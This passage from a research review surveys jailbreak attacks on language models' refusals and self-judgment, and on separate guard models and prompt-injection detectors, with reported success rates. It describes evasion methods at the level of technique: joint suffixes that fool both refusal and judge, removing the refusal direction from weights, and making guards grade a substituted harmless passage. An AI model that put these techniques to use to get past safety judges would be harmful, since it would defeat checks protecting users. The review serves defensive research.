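With 100 requests, the margin of error on a rate such as 57% is about ten points in either direction. The choice of suffix adds further uncertainty, because the researchers used the same suffix for all 100 requests, and another might have done much better or worse. When they tried three joint suffixes with Llama-2 both answering and judging, the joint success rates were 20%, 35% and 44%.

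### What a joint attack costs the attacker

An attacker who must also fool the judge has less freedom to make the model comply, and Brown and colleagues found that compliance usually fell. With a suffix optimized only to overcome refusal, Vicuna complied with 95% of requests. With a suffix optimized against both roles, where the judge read the prompt, it complied with 81%. The judge then stopped some of those, leaving 57%. For Llama-2, compliance fell from 45% to 27%, and the judge stopped none of the requests it complied with.

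In the Llama-2 experiment, the check never flagged a prompt, but it was still useful because the attacker had to compromise to design a suffix that got past it. That compromise accounted for the entire reduction. This kind of protection lasts only until attackers find prompts that serve both goals equally well.

Some of the paper's results suggest that such prompts exist. In one test, a joint suffix made Llama-2 comply with 63% of requests, compared with 45% for the suffix designed only to overcome refusal. Among the three suffixes tried separately on Llama-2, the strongest made it comply with 66% of requests, and the joint success rate of 44% was almost the same as the success rate with no judge. Brown and colleagues attribute the wide variation to unpredictable interactions within the suffix. The variation may also mean that the original suffix for Llama-2 was far from the best available,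 in which case 45% understates how vulnerable the undefended model was.

The choice of joint attack mattered as much as the choice of model. When the judge read only the prompt, joint attacks succeeded 18 to 59% of the time on Vicuna and 4 to 27% on Llama-2, depending on which of three methods was used to build them. A developer who tried only the weakest attack would have concluded that self-judgment was quite robust. Carlini and Wagner drew the same lesson from their work on image detectors.

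A more recent paper, *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), tested an attack that also tried to evade a detector, though this detector reads the model's internal signals rather than asking the model for a verdict. On 70 prompts, trying to evade the detector reduced its detection rate only from 98.6% to 84.3%. It also reduced the share of prompts that jailbroke the model from 25.7% to 7.0%, because the altered prompts had lost much of their meaning. In one case the model answered an imaginary coding question instead of the harmful request. A better search might find prompts that evade the detector with a smaller drop in jailbreak success.

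### When the judge reads only the answer

Brown and colleagues suggested that a judge that never reads the prompt should be harder to attack. They tested this with a separate joint attack designed to elicit a harmful answer that the judge would rate as harmless.

| Model in both roles | Judge reads | Model complied | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Answer | 23% | 21% |
| Vicuna-7B | Answer | 67% | 67% |
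| Llama-2 | Prompt and answer | 48% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | Prompt and answer | 80% | 21% |

Vicuna judged all 67 answers that the attack obtained to be harmless. This gave the highest joint success rate in the paper for a model that judges itself, above the 57 to 59% from the strongest attacks on a judge that reads only prompts. The rate fell to 21% when the judge read the prompt as well as the answer. In these tests, hiding the attacker's words from the judge therefore helped this attack on balance, probably in part because a harmful request gives the judge a second chance to notice what the answer is for.

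The attack was unreliable, and its success depended on how consistently the answering model followed the attack's instructions. Vicuna followed them less often when the target was Llama Guard 2 than when it was Vicuna itself. More capable models follow instructions more dependably, which could make them easier to use against their own judge, but they may also be better judges. These results don't show which effect would be larger.

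Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their joint attacks are baselines rather than the strongest possible, that they tested only attacks that use suffixes, and that all their requests were in English. Their main practical conclusion is that a system with self-judgment is still safer under attack than one without it. For Vicuna and Llama-2, this held in nearly all their tests, though once by only a single percentage point. The conclusion covers only the attacks they tried, and a stronger attack might remove the benefit altogether.

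### How much depends on the question put to the judge

So far, "the model's judgment" has meant its answer to one question. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested two questions on the same prompts. With both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one copy of the model answered the prompt while another copy judged it. The direct question asked the judge to point out any part of the prompt that might violate its safety policies. The intent question asked it to summarize in one sentence what the user really wanted, then judge that summary.

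They used ten existing attacks, none of them aimed at the judge. For nine attacks, they counted any answer without refusal words as a success. The tenth consisted of harmful requests in Bengali, and GPT-4 scored the answers. The table shows failure rates averaged over the ten attacks.

| Model in both roles | Question to the judge | Refusal failed | Judgment failed | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
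| GPT-3.5 | Direct | 65.5% | 88.3% | 59.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Intent | 65.5% | 32.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 31.5% | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | Intent | 31.5% | 14.7% | 9.4% |

With the direct question, GPT-3.5's judgment failed at least as often as its refusal on all ten attacks. On the set of handwritten prompts, it refused about three quarters but flagged under 2%. This is the reverse of the usual gap, even though nobody had tried to fool the judge. With the intent question, the judgment failed less often than the refusal on eight of the ten attacks.

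GPT-3.5 could evidently recognize much of the harm that it missed when asked directly, so those misses do not prove that it lacked the knowledge. Likewise, a correct answer to one question does not show that the model will recognize the harm whenever it matters. GPT-4 did better on the direct question, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its greater ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones without help.

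With the check, the share of 805 ordinary prompts that the models answered fell by at most 2.7 percentage points, so the gains did not come from flagging everything. However, GPT-4 was weaker at judging the Bengali requests. It gave harmful answers to only 7.6% of them, but judged 14.2% harmless when asked directly and 30.4% when asked about intent. Some of the safe answers may have come from misunderstanding the request rather than refusing it, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-4's refusal was more robust than its judgment in Bengali.

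These results matter for joint attacks because an attacker has to defeat the question that the developer uses. Brown and colleagues used one question for each arrangement and model, so their joint success rates may depend as much on the wording as on the models. The same suffixes might have failed against a better question, though an attacker who knew the new wording could then optimize against it.

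### Tests on newer models

Few studies since 2024 have attacked both the refusal and the self-judgment of one model. Apart from a security company's test of a shipped guardrail, the closest is *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which a model grades how harmful each prompt is before answering it. The check uses the probabilities the model assigns to all the possible grades, rather than the grade it writes. The model rates separately how malicious and how harmless the prompt is, and it gets example requests with suitable grades to guide its grading.

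Most of the attack results are for Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024. The table shows averages for six existing attacks that were not designed to fool the judge, with and without the example requests, and for three attacks that adapted their prompts over several rounds.

| Test on Llama-3-8B in both roles | Refusal failed | Judgment failed | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six existing attacks | 10.0% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
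| Six existing attacks, judge without examples | 10.0% | 70.3% | 7.3% |
| Three adaptive attacks | 51.3% | 8.3% | 2.7% |

The full check flagged an average of 1.9% of harmless prompts across four test sets, and 6.3% in the set designed to look harmful. Without the examples, the judge missed 70% of attack prompts, while the model failed to refuse only 10%. Here too, a model that refused fairly well judged poorly until the question was set up carefully.

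The low joint rate under adaptive attack is encouraging but hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that the attacks received feedback from both the model and the judge, but in another they mention feedback only from the model. If the feedback came only from the model, the attacks had no information about whether they were fooling the judge. The attack with the highest joint rate, 6%, got one in five of its prompts past the judge.

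The researchers also attacked the judge directly, searching for additions to existing jailbreaks that would make it answer "allow". None of the prompts got past the check. However, the attack hardly helped against two other checks either. Llama Guard let through fewer prompts with the additions (47.1%) than without them (56.2%), and for a check that used the direct question from Wang and colleagues, the share rose only from 26.0% to 29.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the search targeted one specific grade, while their check combines the probabilities of many. An attack optimized against the combined score and the refusal at the same time would be a much better test.

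They also tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026. It gave harmful answers to only 0.1% of the attack prompts on average. As a judge, it flagged every attack prompt and passed all of about 2,100 harmless ones. No other check they compared separated the two groups perfectly on this model. But none of the attacks on Qwen3.5-9B targeted the judge, and so few got past its refusals that the results give almost no information about whether it would still flag an attack it had failed to refuse.

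None of these experiments let the judge reason at length before giving a verdict. The check by Zhang and colleagues uses only the probabilities for the first token of the judge's reply, and the closest Wang and colleagues came to reasoning was a one-sentence summary. The summary greatly improved GPT-3.5's judgment, so longer reasoning might also help, though it would give an attacker more text to influence.

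*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests adaptive attacks on a different kind of check, a detector that uses the internal states of diffusion language models. These models refine many words of an answer in parallel instead of writing them one after another. Attackers who could see the detector's score and revise their prompts up to nine times got a harmful answer past it for 11% of their goals. The paper leaves gradient-based attacks on the detector for future work.

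*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) includes an attack with full access to the model's weights. The paper's check compares the intention of the prompt with that of the answer, and the attack tried to evade this comparison while keeping the answer harmful. The check withstood the attack, and attempts that aimed only for compliance often produced off-topic or meaningless answers. But the model under attack was Vicuna-7B, the same 2023 model that Brown and colleagues used.

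## Evidence from inside the model and from altered weights

The experiments above recorded the answers, refusals and verdicts that models wrote. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine what happens inside it while it reads a jailbreak. If the model complies but still represents the prompt as harmful, it probably complied for some reason other than a failure to recognize the harm. They can also change the weights until the model answers harmful requests, then check whether its judgments of harmfulness have changed too.

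### Finding a direction and testing it

A model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and have found that some concepts correspond to directions in this space.

The standard way to find a direction is the difference of means. Researchers give the model a set *H* of harmful prompts and a set *B* of harmless ones, record the activations *h*(*x*) at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

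*v* = mean of *h*(*x*) over *H* − mean of *h*(*x*) over *B*.

They then rescale *v* to length 1 and use *h*(*x*)·*v* as an internal signal of harm for a new prompt *x*. It measures how far the prompt's activations point in the harmful direction.

Such a signal might reflect something that merely accompanies harm, such as violent vocabulary. Steering tests whether the direction *v* affects the model's output. Researchers add a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model runs (*h*′ = *h* + α*v*), or remove their component along *v* (*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*), and see how the output changes.

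Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made the model refuse harmless ones. But models normally refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two sets could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. The effect of adding it doesn't show which, because a model that mistook a harmless request for a harmful one would refuse it too.

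### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao and colleagues separated the two by adding harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused showed the reverse. The activations therefore seem to reflect harm at the first position and the coming refusal or answer at the second.

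The difference of means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama 2, this direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish the two directions. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", and steering the opposite way changed the answer for a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No". These results connect an internal signal to the model's own judgment of harm when asked.

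The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Steering along it left the verdict on harmless requests at "No", which Zhao and colleagues took as a sign that the model's judgment had not changed. But steering toward refusal also makes the word "No" more likely. It produced "No" for harmful requests, where that verdict was wrong, so it could have produced "No" for harmless requests whatever the model's judgment was.

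Zhao and colleagues then looked at three kinds of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, persuasion and ready-made prompt templates. The refusal signal was low across these attacks, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of them. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It still missed a quarter of them, even though they were written to persuade the model to answer, not to evade a detector.

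### Role-play and the loss of signal before the answer

More recent work on role-play supports the idea that the harm signal can survive a jailbreak. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into four role-play prompts. Across four models, role-play cut average refusal rates for the harmful requests from 41–99% to 0–10%.

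In three of the models, the researchers measured how much of the usual internal difference between harmful and harmless requests remained under role-play. A score of 1 means the difference was as strong as without role-play, and 0 means it had disappeared. When role-play overcame a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself but 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. When the model still refused, the score just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30.

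When the researchers restored the lost difference just before the answer, refusals returned, in some settings for every request. However, they computed and tested the edit on the same requests. A related edit, which reversed the effect of the role-play scenario, also increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Such edits may mostly make a model more likely to refuse any request, rather than reconnect refusal to harm.

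The scores also compare averages over groups of prompts, but a filter has to classify each prompt individually. Those averages can differ greatly even when many individual prompts are hard to tell apart.

### Attacks that suppress the harm signal

*HARC* measured harm and refusal at the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues, but found that some attacks suppress the harm signal before the model produces any tokens. The paper compares three types of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One gives the model a persona, one uses another model to reword the request, and one disguises the request as code.

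| Attack | Llama: harm signal | Llama: refusal signal | Qwen: harm and refusal signals | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Strong | Suppressed | Moderate to high | Strong |
| Rewording | Lower than for harmless prompts | Active | Moderate to high | Strong |
| Disguise as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Similar to harmless prompts | Moderate |

The persona attack fits the account of Zhao and colleagues, because Llama represents the request as harmful and complies anyway. The code attack does not fit it in either model. Rewording lowered the harm signal much more in Llama than in Qwen, so recognition of harm depends on the model as well as the attack. *HARC* suggests that the reworded requests resemble educational or safety-minded text, which might explain why they produced an even lower harm signal in Llama than ordinary harmless prompts did.

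Reworded prompts also complicate the paper's claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Llama complied with these prompts even though its refusal signal was active, so a strong refusal signal at the layer shown does not guarantee a refusal.

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) earlier found evidence that a reduced harm signal may be a mechanism common to different types of jailbreak. They also used a direction from one class of jailbreak to make others less effective. *HARC* found more variety between attacks. The two findings are compatible if many attacks weaken the signal but only some remove it.

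When the signal is missing, the internal evidence no longer supports the argument from recognition. But a low signal along one direction does not prove that the model failed to recognize the harm, because the model could represent it in some other way. Similarly, the intent question led GPT-3.5 to detect harm that it missed when asked the direct question.

The last column of the table shows the harm signal returning as the model writes its answer. *HARC* concludes that the model recognizes harmful content as it generates it, but too late to change course. This fits the finding that judges often do well with a plainly worded answer. But the paper plots each attack only at the token where its signals peaked, so it doesn't show how long the harm signal lasted. An attacker can also try to make the answer look harmless, as Brown and colleagues did successfully with Vicuna.

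### Training refusal and recognition together

*HARC* uses these results to design a training method. Let *p*_harm be the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and let *p*_ref be the corresponding figure for refusal at the end of the prompt. For a harmful prompt, training adds the penalty

max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref), with *m* = 0.5.

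For harmful prompts, the penalty disappears only when both signals reach 0.5. For harmless prompts, training penalizes any positive value of either signal. The method also applies similar penalties to the start of the answer, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and discourages changes in how it answers harmless ones. *HARC* describes this as coupling, but the formula trains both signals to be high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones without directly tying one to the other.

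The table gives attack success rates before and after training, along with refusals on two sets of prompts that test for excessive caution.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Fictional framing | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Disguise as code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
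| Average of the four attacks | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |
| Unnecessary refusals, XSTest | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Unnecessary refusals, CoCoNot | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Average scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. Ordinary refusal training on the same data also helped, but it left average attack success at 15.7% for Llama and 25.7% for Qwen, and it made the models refuse 24% and 34% of harmless prompts on XSTest. So the penalties on the internal signals contributed something that refusal examples alone did not.

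The method helped least against prompts disguised as code. *HARC* explains that training can only strengthen a signal that is already present, and these prompts produced almost none. Theory predicts this weakness, because a refusal trained to match a judgment fails wherever the judgment does. Training reduced the code attack's success rate more in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but the attack still worked 24.2% of the time, down from 68.8%.

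The results for reworded prompts are more surprising. Before training, Llama's harm signal was lower for these prompts than for harmless ones, but after training they moved into the region of ordinary harmful prompts. The training therefore seems to have improved Llama's recognition of harm, as well as making it refuse when it recognizes harm.

The protection caused little loss of ability and few additional unnecessary refusals, but fine-tuning on only about 160 harmful examples removed it. *HARC* attributes this to the narrowness of the change, which also preserved the model's abilities. The paper does not test adaptive attacks designed to defeat the coupling, and it says such tests are necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment.

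### Models retrained to comply

Someone who runs an altered model on their own computer can leave out any safety check. Altered weights matter more when a company lets customers fine-tune a model that it hosts, or when a developer uses a retrained model as its own judge. In those cases, an attack on the weights might damage the model's harmfulness judgments as well as its tendency to refuse.

Kabir and Tiganj altered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways. They used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers, used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to imitate such answers, and edited the weights directly to remove the refusal direction. The two training methods used 64 harmful prompts. All the altered models scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness.

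The researchers then had each model rate harmful prompts without answering them, scoring how clearly each prompt violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it requested. In a separate test, they told the model to reflect on safety before answering.

| Model | Alteration | Judgment in the audit | Harmfulness without and with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
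| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | Close to the original | 5.0 → 1.0 |
| Qwen | Supervised fine-tuning | Collapsed | 4.8 → 4.1 |
| Qwen | Refusal direction removed | Partly degraded | Moderate fall |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | Close to the original | 5.0 → 2.7 |
| Llama | Supervised fine-tuning | Collapsed | 4.9 → 2.5 |
| Llama | Refusal direction removed | Close to the original | Larger fall than in Qwen |

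The models altered by reinforcement learning clearly recognized harmful requests but did not refuse them. Restoring the original refusal direction brought back only part of their refusal behavior. It strongly restored refusal in the models from which researchers had removed that direction, and had no effect on the models altered by supervised fine-tuning.

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works when a model has kept its judgment but that it has a negligible effect after supervised fine-tuning. That holds for Qwen but not for Llama. Reflection lowered the fine-tuned Llama's harmfulness by 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points for the version that had kept its judgment. Either the fine-tuned Llama kept some ability to recognize harm that the audit missed, or reflection made its answers less harmful for another reason.

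A general loss of ability could explain part of the collapse in judgment. On an instruction-following test, supervised fine-tuning cut Qwen's score from 68.9 to 24.9 and Llama's from 60.3 to 23.6. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 76.9 to 2.4. A model this damaged might fail an audit because it can't follow the questions, even if it still represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Kabir and Tiganj also note that they did not repeat the training with different random seeds or fully match the settings of the two training methods, so some of the contrast between the methods may come from the particular runs and settings they used.

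Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the internal signal of harm. Their results may differ from Kabir and Tiganj's partly because they measured activations, while Kabir and Tiganj asked for explicit verdicts. A model could lose the ability to state a judgment but keep an internal trace of it. The two teams may also have trained their models to different extents.

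A developer who hosts fine-tuned models is safer using an unaltered copy of the model to judge harmfulness. A customer's training can't damage that copy, although a prompt can still fool it.

### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

A judge can also deteriorate without an attacker. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They did this to imitate a company adapting a guard to its own field.

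Granite Guardian, a small guard model from IBM, went from refusing 85% of harmful test prompts to refusing none. Its outputs became incoherent, and every measured difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts fell to zero. A failure this complete could come more from general damage to the model than from a specific loss of knowledge about harm. The refusal rate fell from 35% to 5% for WildGuard, another guard model, but rose from 5% to 15% for Llama Guard 3.

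These percentages are a poor measure of how well the guards work. They come from only 20 prompts and a keyword search that classed 90% of the original Llama Guard's outputs as neither refusal nor compliance. A broader test of WildGuard, using four collections of harmful requests, gives better evidence. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning, but fell to 3.6% when Hossain and colleagues added a penalty to preserve the model's internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

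WildGuard also shows why a developer can't rely on one internal measure. After ordinary fine-tuning, the guard failed more often, and its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts moved closer together. But a score that compares this distance with the spread within each group rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, so by that score the guard still separated the prompts as well as before.

### A readable signal is not yet a robust one

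Some attacks leave the harm signal unchanged for reasons unrelated to its robustness. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied an attack that controls the beginning of the model's answer. The attack cut refusals by a small Qwen model from 100% to 3%. A detector reading the end of the prompt still gave an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1 to the prompts that the model now answered. But as Kwon acknowledges, the attack could not have changed the activations the detector read, because it acts after the model has processed the prompt. Any filter that reads only the prompt would also be unaffected by this attack, but may still fail when an attacker changes the prompt.

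Ordinary differences in wording also affected Kwon's detector. It gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests from the collection used in its training, but 0.49 to unsafe requests from another collection. Training on more varied requests helped it catch more unsafe ones, but raised its false positive rate from 12% to 64% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A signal can therefore look almost perfect on one set of prompts and be unreliable on another, even without an attack.

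Steering has a similar limit. It can show that a signal affects the verdict, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to change that signal by rewriting the prompt. A signal that stays strong under attack may be robust, or the attack may not have targeted it. Testing this requires an attack that tries to suppress both the signal and the refusal while still getting a useful harmful answer. The attack in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* lost most of its success when it also tried to evade an internal detector, which is some evidence that these aims conflict. But the rewording and code attacks in *HARC* suppressed Llama's harm signal and still worked, even though they weren't designed to suppress it.

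## Tests of separate guard models against adaptive attackers

Only attacks aimed at a harmfulness judgment can show how robust it is. Separate guard models are convenient to test this way because an attacker can learn a lot from their verdicts alone. They are usually smaller than the model they protect, to save time and money, so they may miss disguised harmful content that the larger model would recognize.

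### Fixed test sets

Evaluations of guards usually count their mistakes on a fixed set of prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly downloadable guards this way, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The table shows six of the ten. Its last column also counts replies with no clear verdict.

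| Guard | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Wrong on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 35.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 2.7% |

Qwen3Guard did best on the public prompts but scored 57 points lower on the new ones. Young's figures imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29 and 36% of the harmful new ones. The difference in the number of harmless prompts, about 500 in the public group and 10 in the new one, therefore does not explain the drop.

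Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts during training, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts may also be less clearly harmful. Many present a request as ordinary business or research, and one of the printed examples is a general security question that a careful person might also let through. Part of the fall may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. The margin of error on the new prompts, about eight points, is small by comparison.

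Young recommends considering the guards whose accuracy fell least, Granite Guardian 3.2 and the small Llama Guard 3. But they got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong, which would make them hard to use.

Two guards sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. An automated check for long, conversational replies found this in 13.6% of the responses from Nvidia's Nemotron guard and 11.1% of those from Granite Guardian 3.2. Young attributes this to developers building such guards by retraining chat models, which can revert to answering requests. A model judging its own prompts might have the same problem.

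Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, so the results don't cover the classifiers that companies run in production. The test measures how guards handle unfamiliar prompts. No one revised the prompts in response to a guard's verdicts, so an attacker who adapts could do better.

### Prompt-injection detectors under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They assumed an attacker who knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to learn whether each defense could be broken at all. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

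Four of the defenses were detectors for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. The automated attacker could test up to 800 versions of the injected text for each task. It saw the detector's verdict and confidence score as well as the agent's output, but did not use the weights of either. The success rates count only attacks that got past the detector and made the agent carry out the hidden instruction. These detectors judge whether text contains an injection rather than whether it is harmful.

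| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on Gemini, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 71% of the time. It was the most robust of the four, at a high price, since the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues report this loss instead of a false positive rate. PromptGuard cost the agent almost nothing but also gave it almost no protection. (The figures for Protect AI leave out some tasks that the detector made impossible, which may be why GPT-5 Mini appears to do worse with it than without it.)

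The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to attack the same kinds of systems. The participants did not know whether a defense was present. In the 29 scenarios that people and the automated search both attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the humans, because many people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

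These results don't measure how often an attacker could fool a judge of harmful content. An instruction to send a short email is harmful only if the user did not want it sent, and a detector that sees the text out of context may be unable to tell. A harmfulness judge usually has more evidence in the text itself, because a request for help with a serious crime is harmful whoever writes it. Three of the four detectors were also small text classifiers that understood language far less well than the agents they protected, and Google has not published the design of the fourth, Model Armor. But Carlini and Wagner's work on images showed that a detector's record against fixed attacks is a poor guide to its robustness, and that lesson applies to harmfulness judges too.

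### Joint attacks on models and guards for harmful content

Several papers present joint attacks on a model and a guard that judges harmful content. The attack in *PRP*, which got past a model's check on its own answers, also targets separate guards. *DualBreach* (Huang, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) optimized a single prompt against a model and its guard at the same time. *Super Suffixes* (2025) presents prompts designed to defeat both a model's refusal and a guard. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with guards on both prompts and answers. Earlier attacks never succeeded on a set of severely harmful requests, but a staged attack succeeded on 71% of them with feedback from the system and on 33% when it was developed on a substitute system.

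The last figure is relevant to whether a secret guard is safer than a self-judgment. Developing the attack on a substitute cut the success rate by about half, a larger benefit from secrecy than Carlini and Wagner found for image detectors. However, the researchers used the target's components to choose the best versions of the attack, so an attacker without that access might have done worse. They recommend that developers make all refusals look alike, so that an attacker can't tell whether the model or a guard blocked a prompt. They also advise against releasing guards, or close relatives of them, because attackers could practice on them, but a developer who uses an open-weight model to judge itself can't avoid this.

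### Guards that grade the wrong text

A guard can also fail by correctly judging the wrong text. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found that an attacker could add material to a harmful request so that the guard graded a harmless passage, while the system forwarded the harmful request unchanged. Under this attack, Shieldstral, a small guard model, cleared all 75 requests that it had flagged when they were presented alone.

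Two comparisons suggest that the attack made the guard, Shieldstral, grade a substituted passage instead of the request, without changing how it classified the request itself. When Kanwat told the guard to disregard the request but gave it nothing else to grade, it still flagged every request. When the substituted passage was itself harmful, the guard flagged that too, so it could evidently still tell harmful text from harmless text. If the same thing happened when a model judged harmfulness for itself, a verdict of "harmless" would not show that the model lacked the knowledge to recognize the harm.

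Kanwat tested five guards and found an attack on each that made the guard pass at least 93% of the items it had originally flagged. The explanation fits Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard best. On the other three, the attacks seem to work partly or mainly in other ways. Kanwat did not test whether a model would answer the requests that got through, so these results measure only how often the guards failed.

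The paper's defense retrains the guard to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. Let *f₀*(*x*) be the original guard's score for a text *x*, where a higher score means more harmful. For a text *c* made up of segments *s*, such as a request and the passage added to it, the guard learns to give the score

target(*c*) = max( *f₀*(*c*), max over *s* of *f₀*(*s*) ).

Kanwat also trained a version of the guard to ignore the added passage and match the score of the original text. When the original was harmless and the added passage was harmful, this version flagged 0.8% of the texts, while the guard trained with the maximum flagged all of them.

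| Test on Shieldstral | Original guard | Retrained guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success of attack types left out of training | 75.0% | 0.8–1.6% |
| Harmful texts flagged, no attack | 47.1% | 46.4–46.7% |
| Harmless texts flagged, no attack | 5.9% | 5.2–5.3% |
| Items cleared by an adaptive search | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Items cleared by a search that added only harmless text | 35 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

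The first three rows show that the attacks nearly stop working and that the guard treats ordinary text much as before. However, an adaptive attacker who could see the guard's score and query it up to 300 times per item still got 47 of 50 items past the guard. Trying a long list of known variants got only 4 past it, so a developer who relied on such a list would have thought the guard almost secure.

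On 26 of those 47 items, adding ordinary harmless text got the request past the guard, even though nothing steered the guard toward grading other text. About half of the remaining weakness therefore has little to do with grading the wrong text. The guard's score for a harmful request can fall simply because harmless text accompanies it.

The defense also caused more false alarms on other guards. On Llama Guard 3, it cut the attack's success from 82.0% to 2.5%. But when Kanwat attached the same kind of material to harmless texts, the share flagged rose from 2.4% to 22.5%. On Qwen3Guard, that share rose from 10.5% to 25.9%. Kanwat doesn't know why these increases were so much larger than on Shieldstral, where the share rose only from 0.2% to 0.7%.

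### General models prompted as judges

A self-judgment comes from a general model that has not been trained as a guard. McKenzie and colleagues tested how much such training matters by comparing two guards built from the same model, Google's Gemma 2. One was ShieldGemma, which Google had fine-tuned to detect harmful content, and the other was Gemma 2 itself, prompted with instructions and a few examples. They adjusted both systems to refuse 15% of harmless queries, so neither could gain an advantage by flagging more.

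The prompted general model, Gemma 2, did better overall against three existing attacks on two sets of requests, and no attack got past it on the more dangerous set. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a false positive rate of 15% is too high for most uses. At a lower rate, both guards would probably miss more attacks. The staged attack that succeeded on 71% of requests targeted the same prompted Gemma 2, so resisting the existing attacks did not make it robust.

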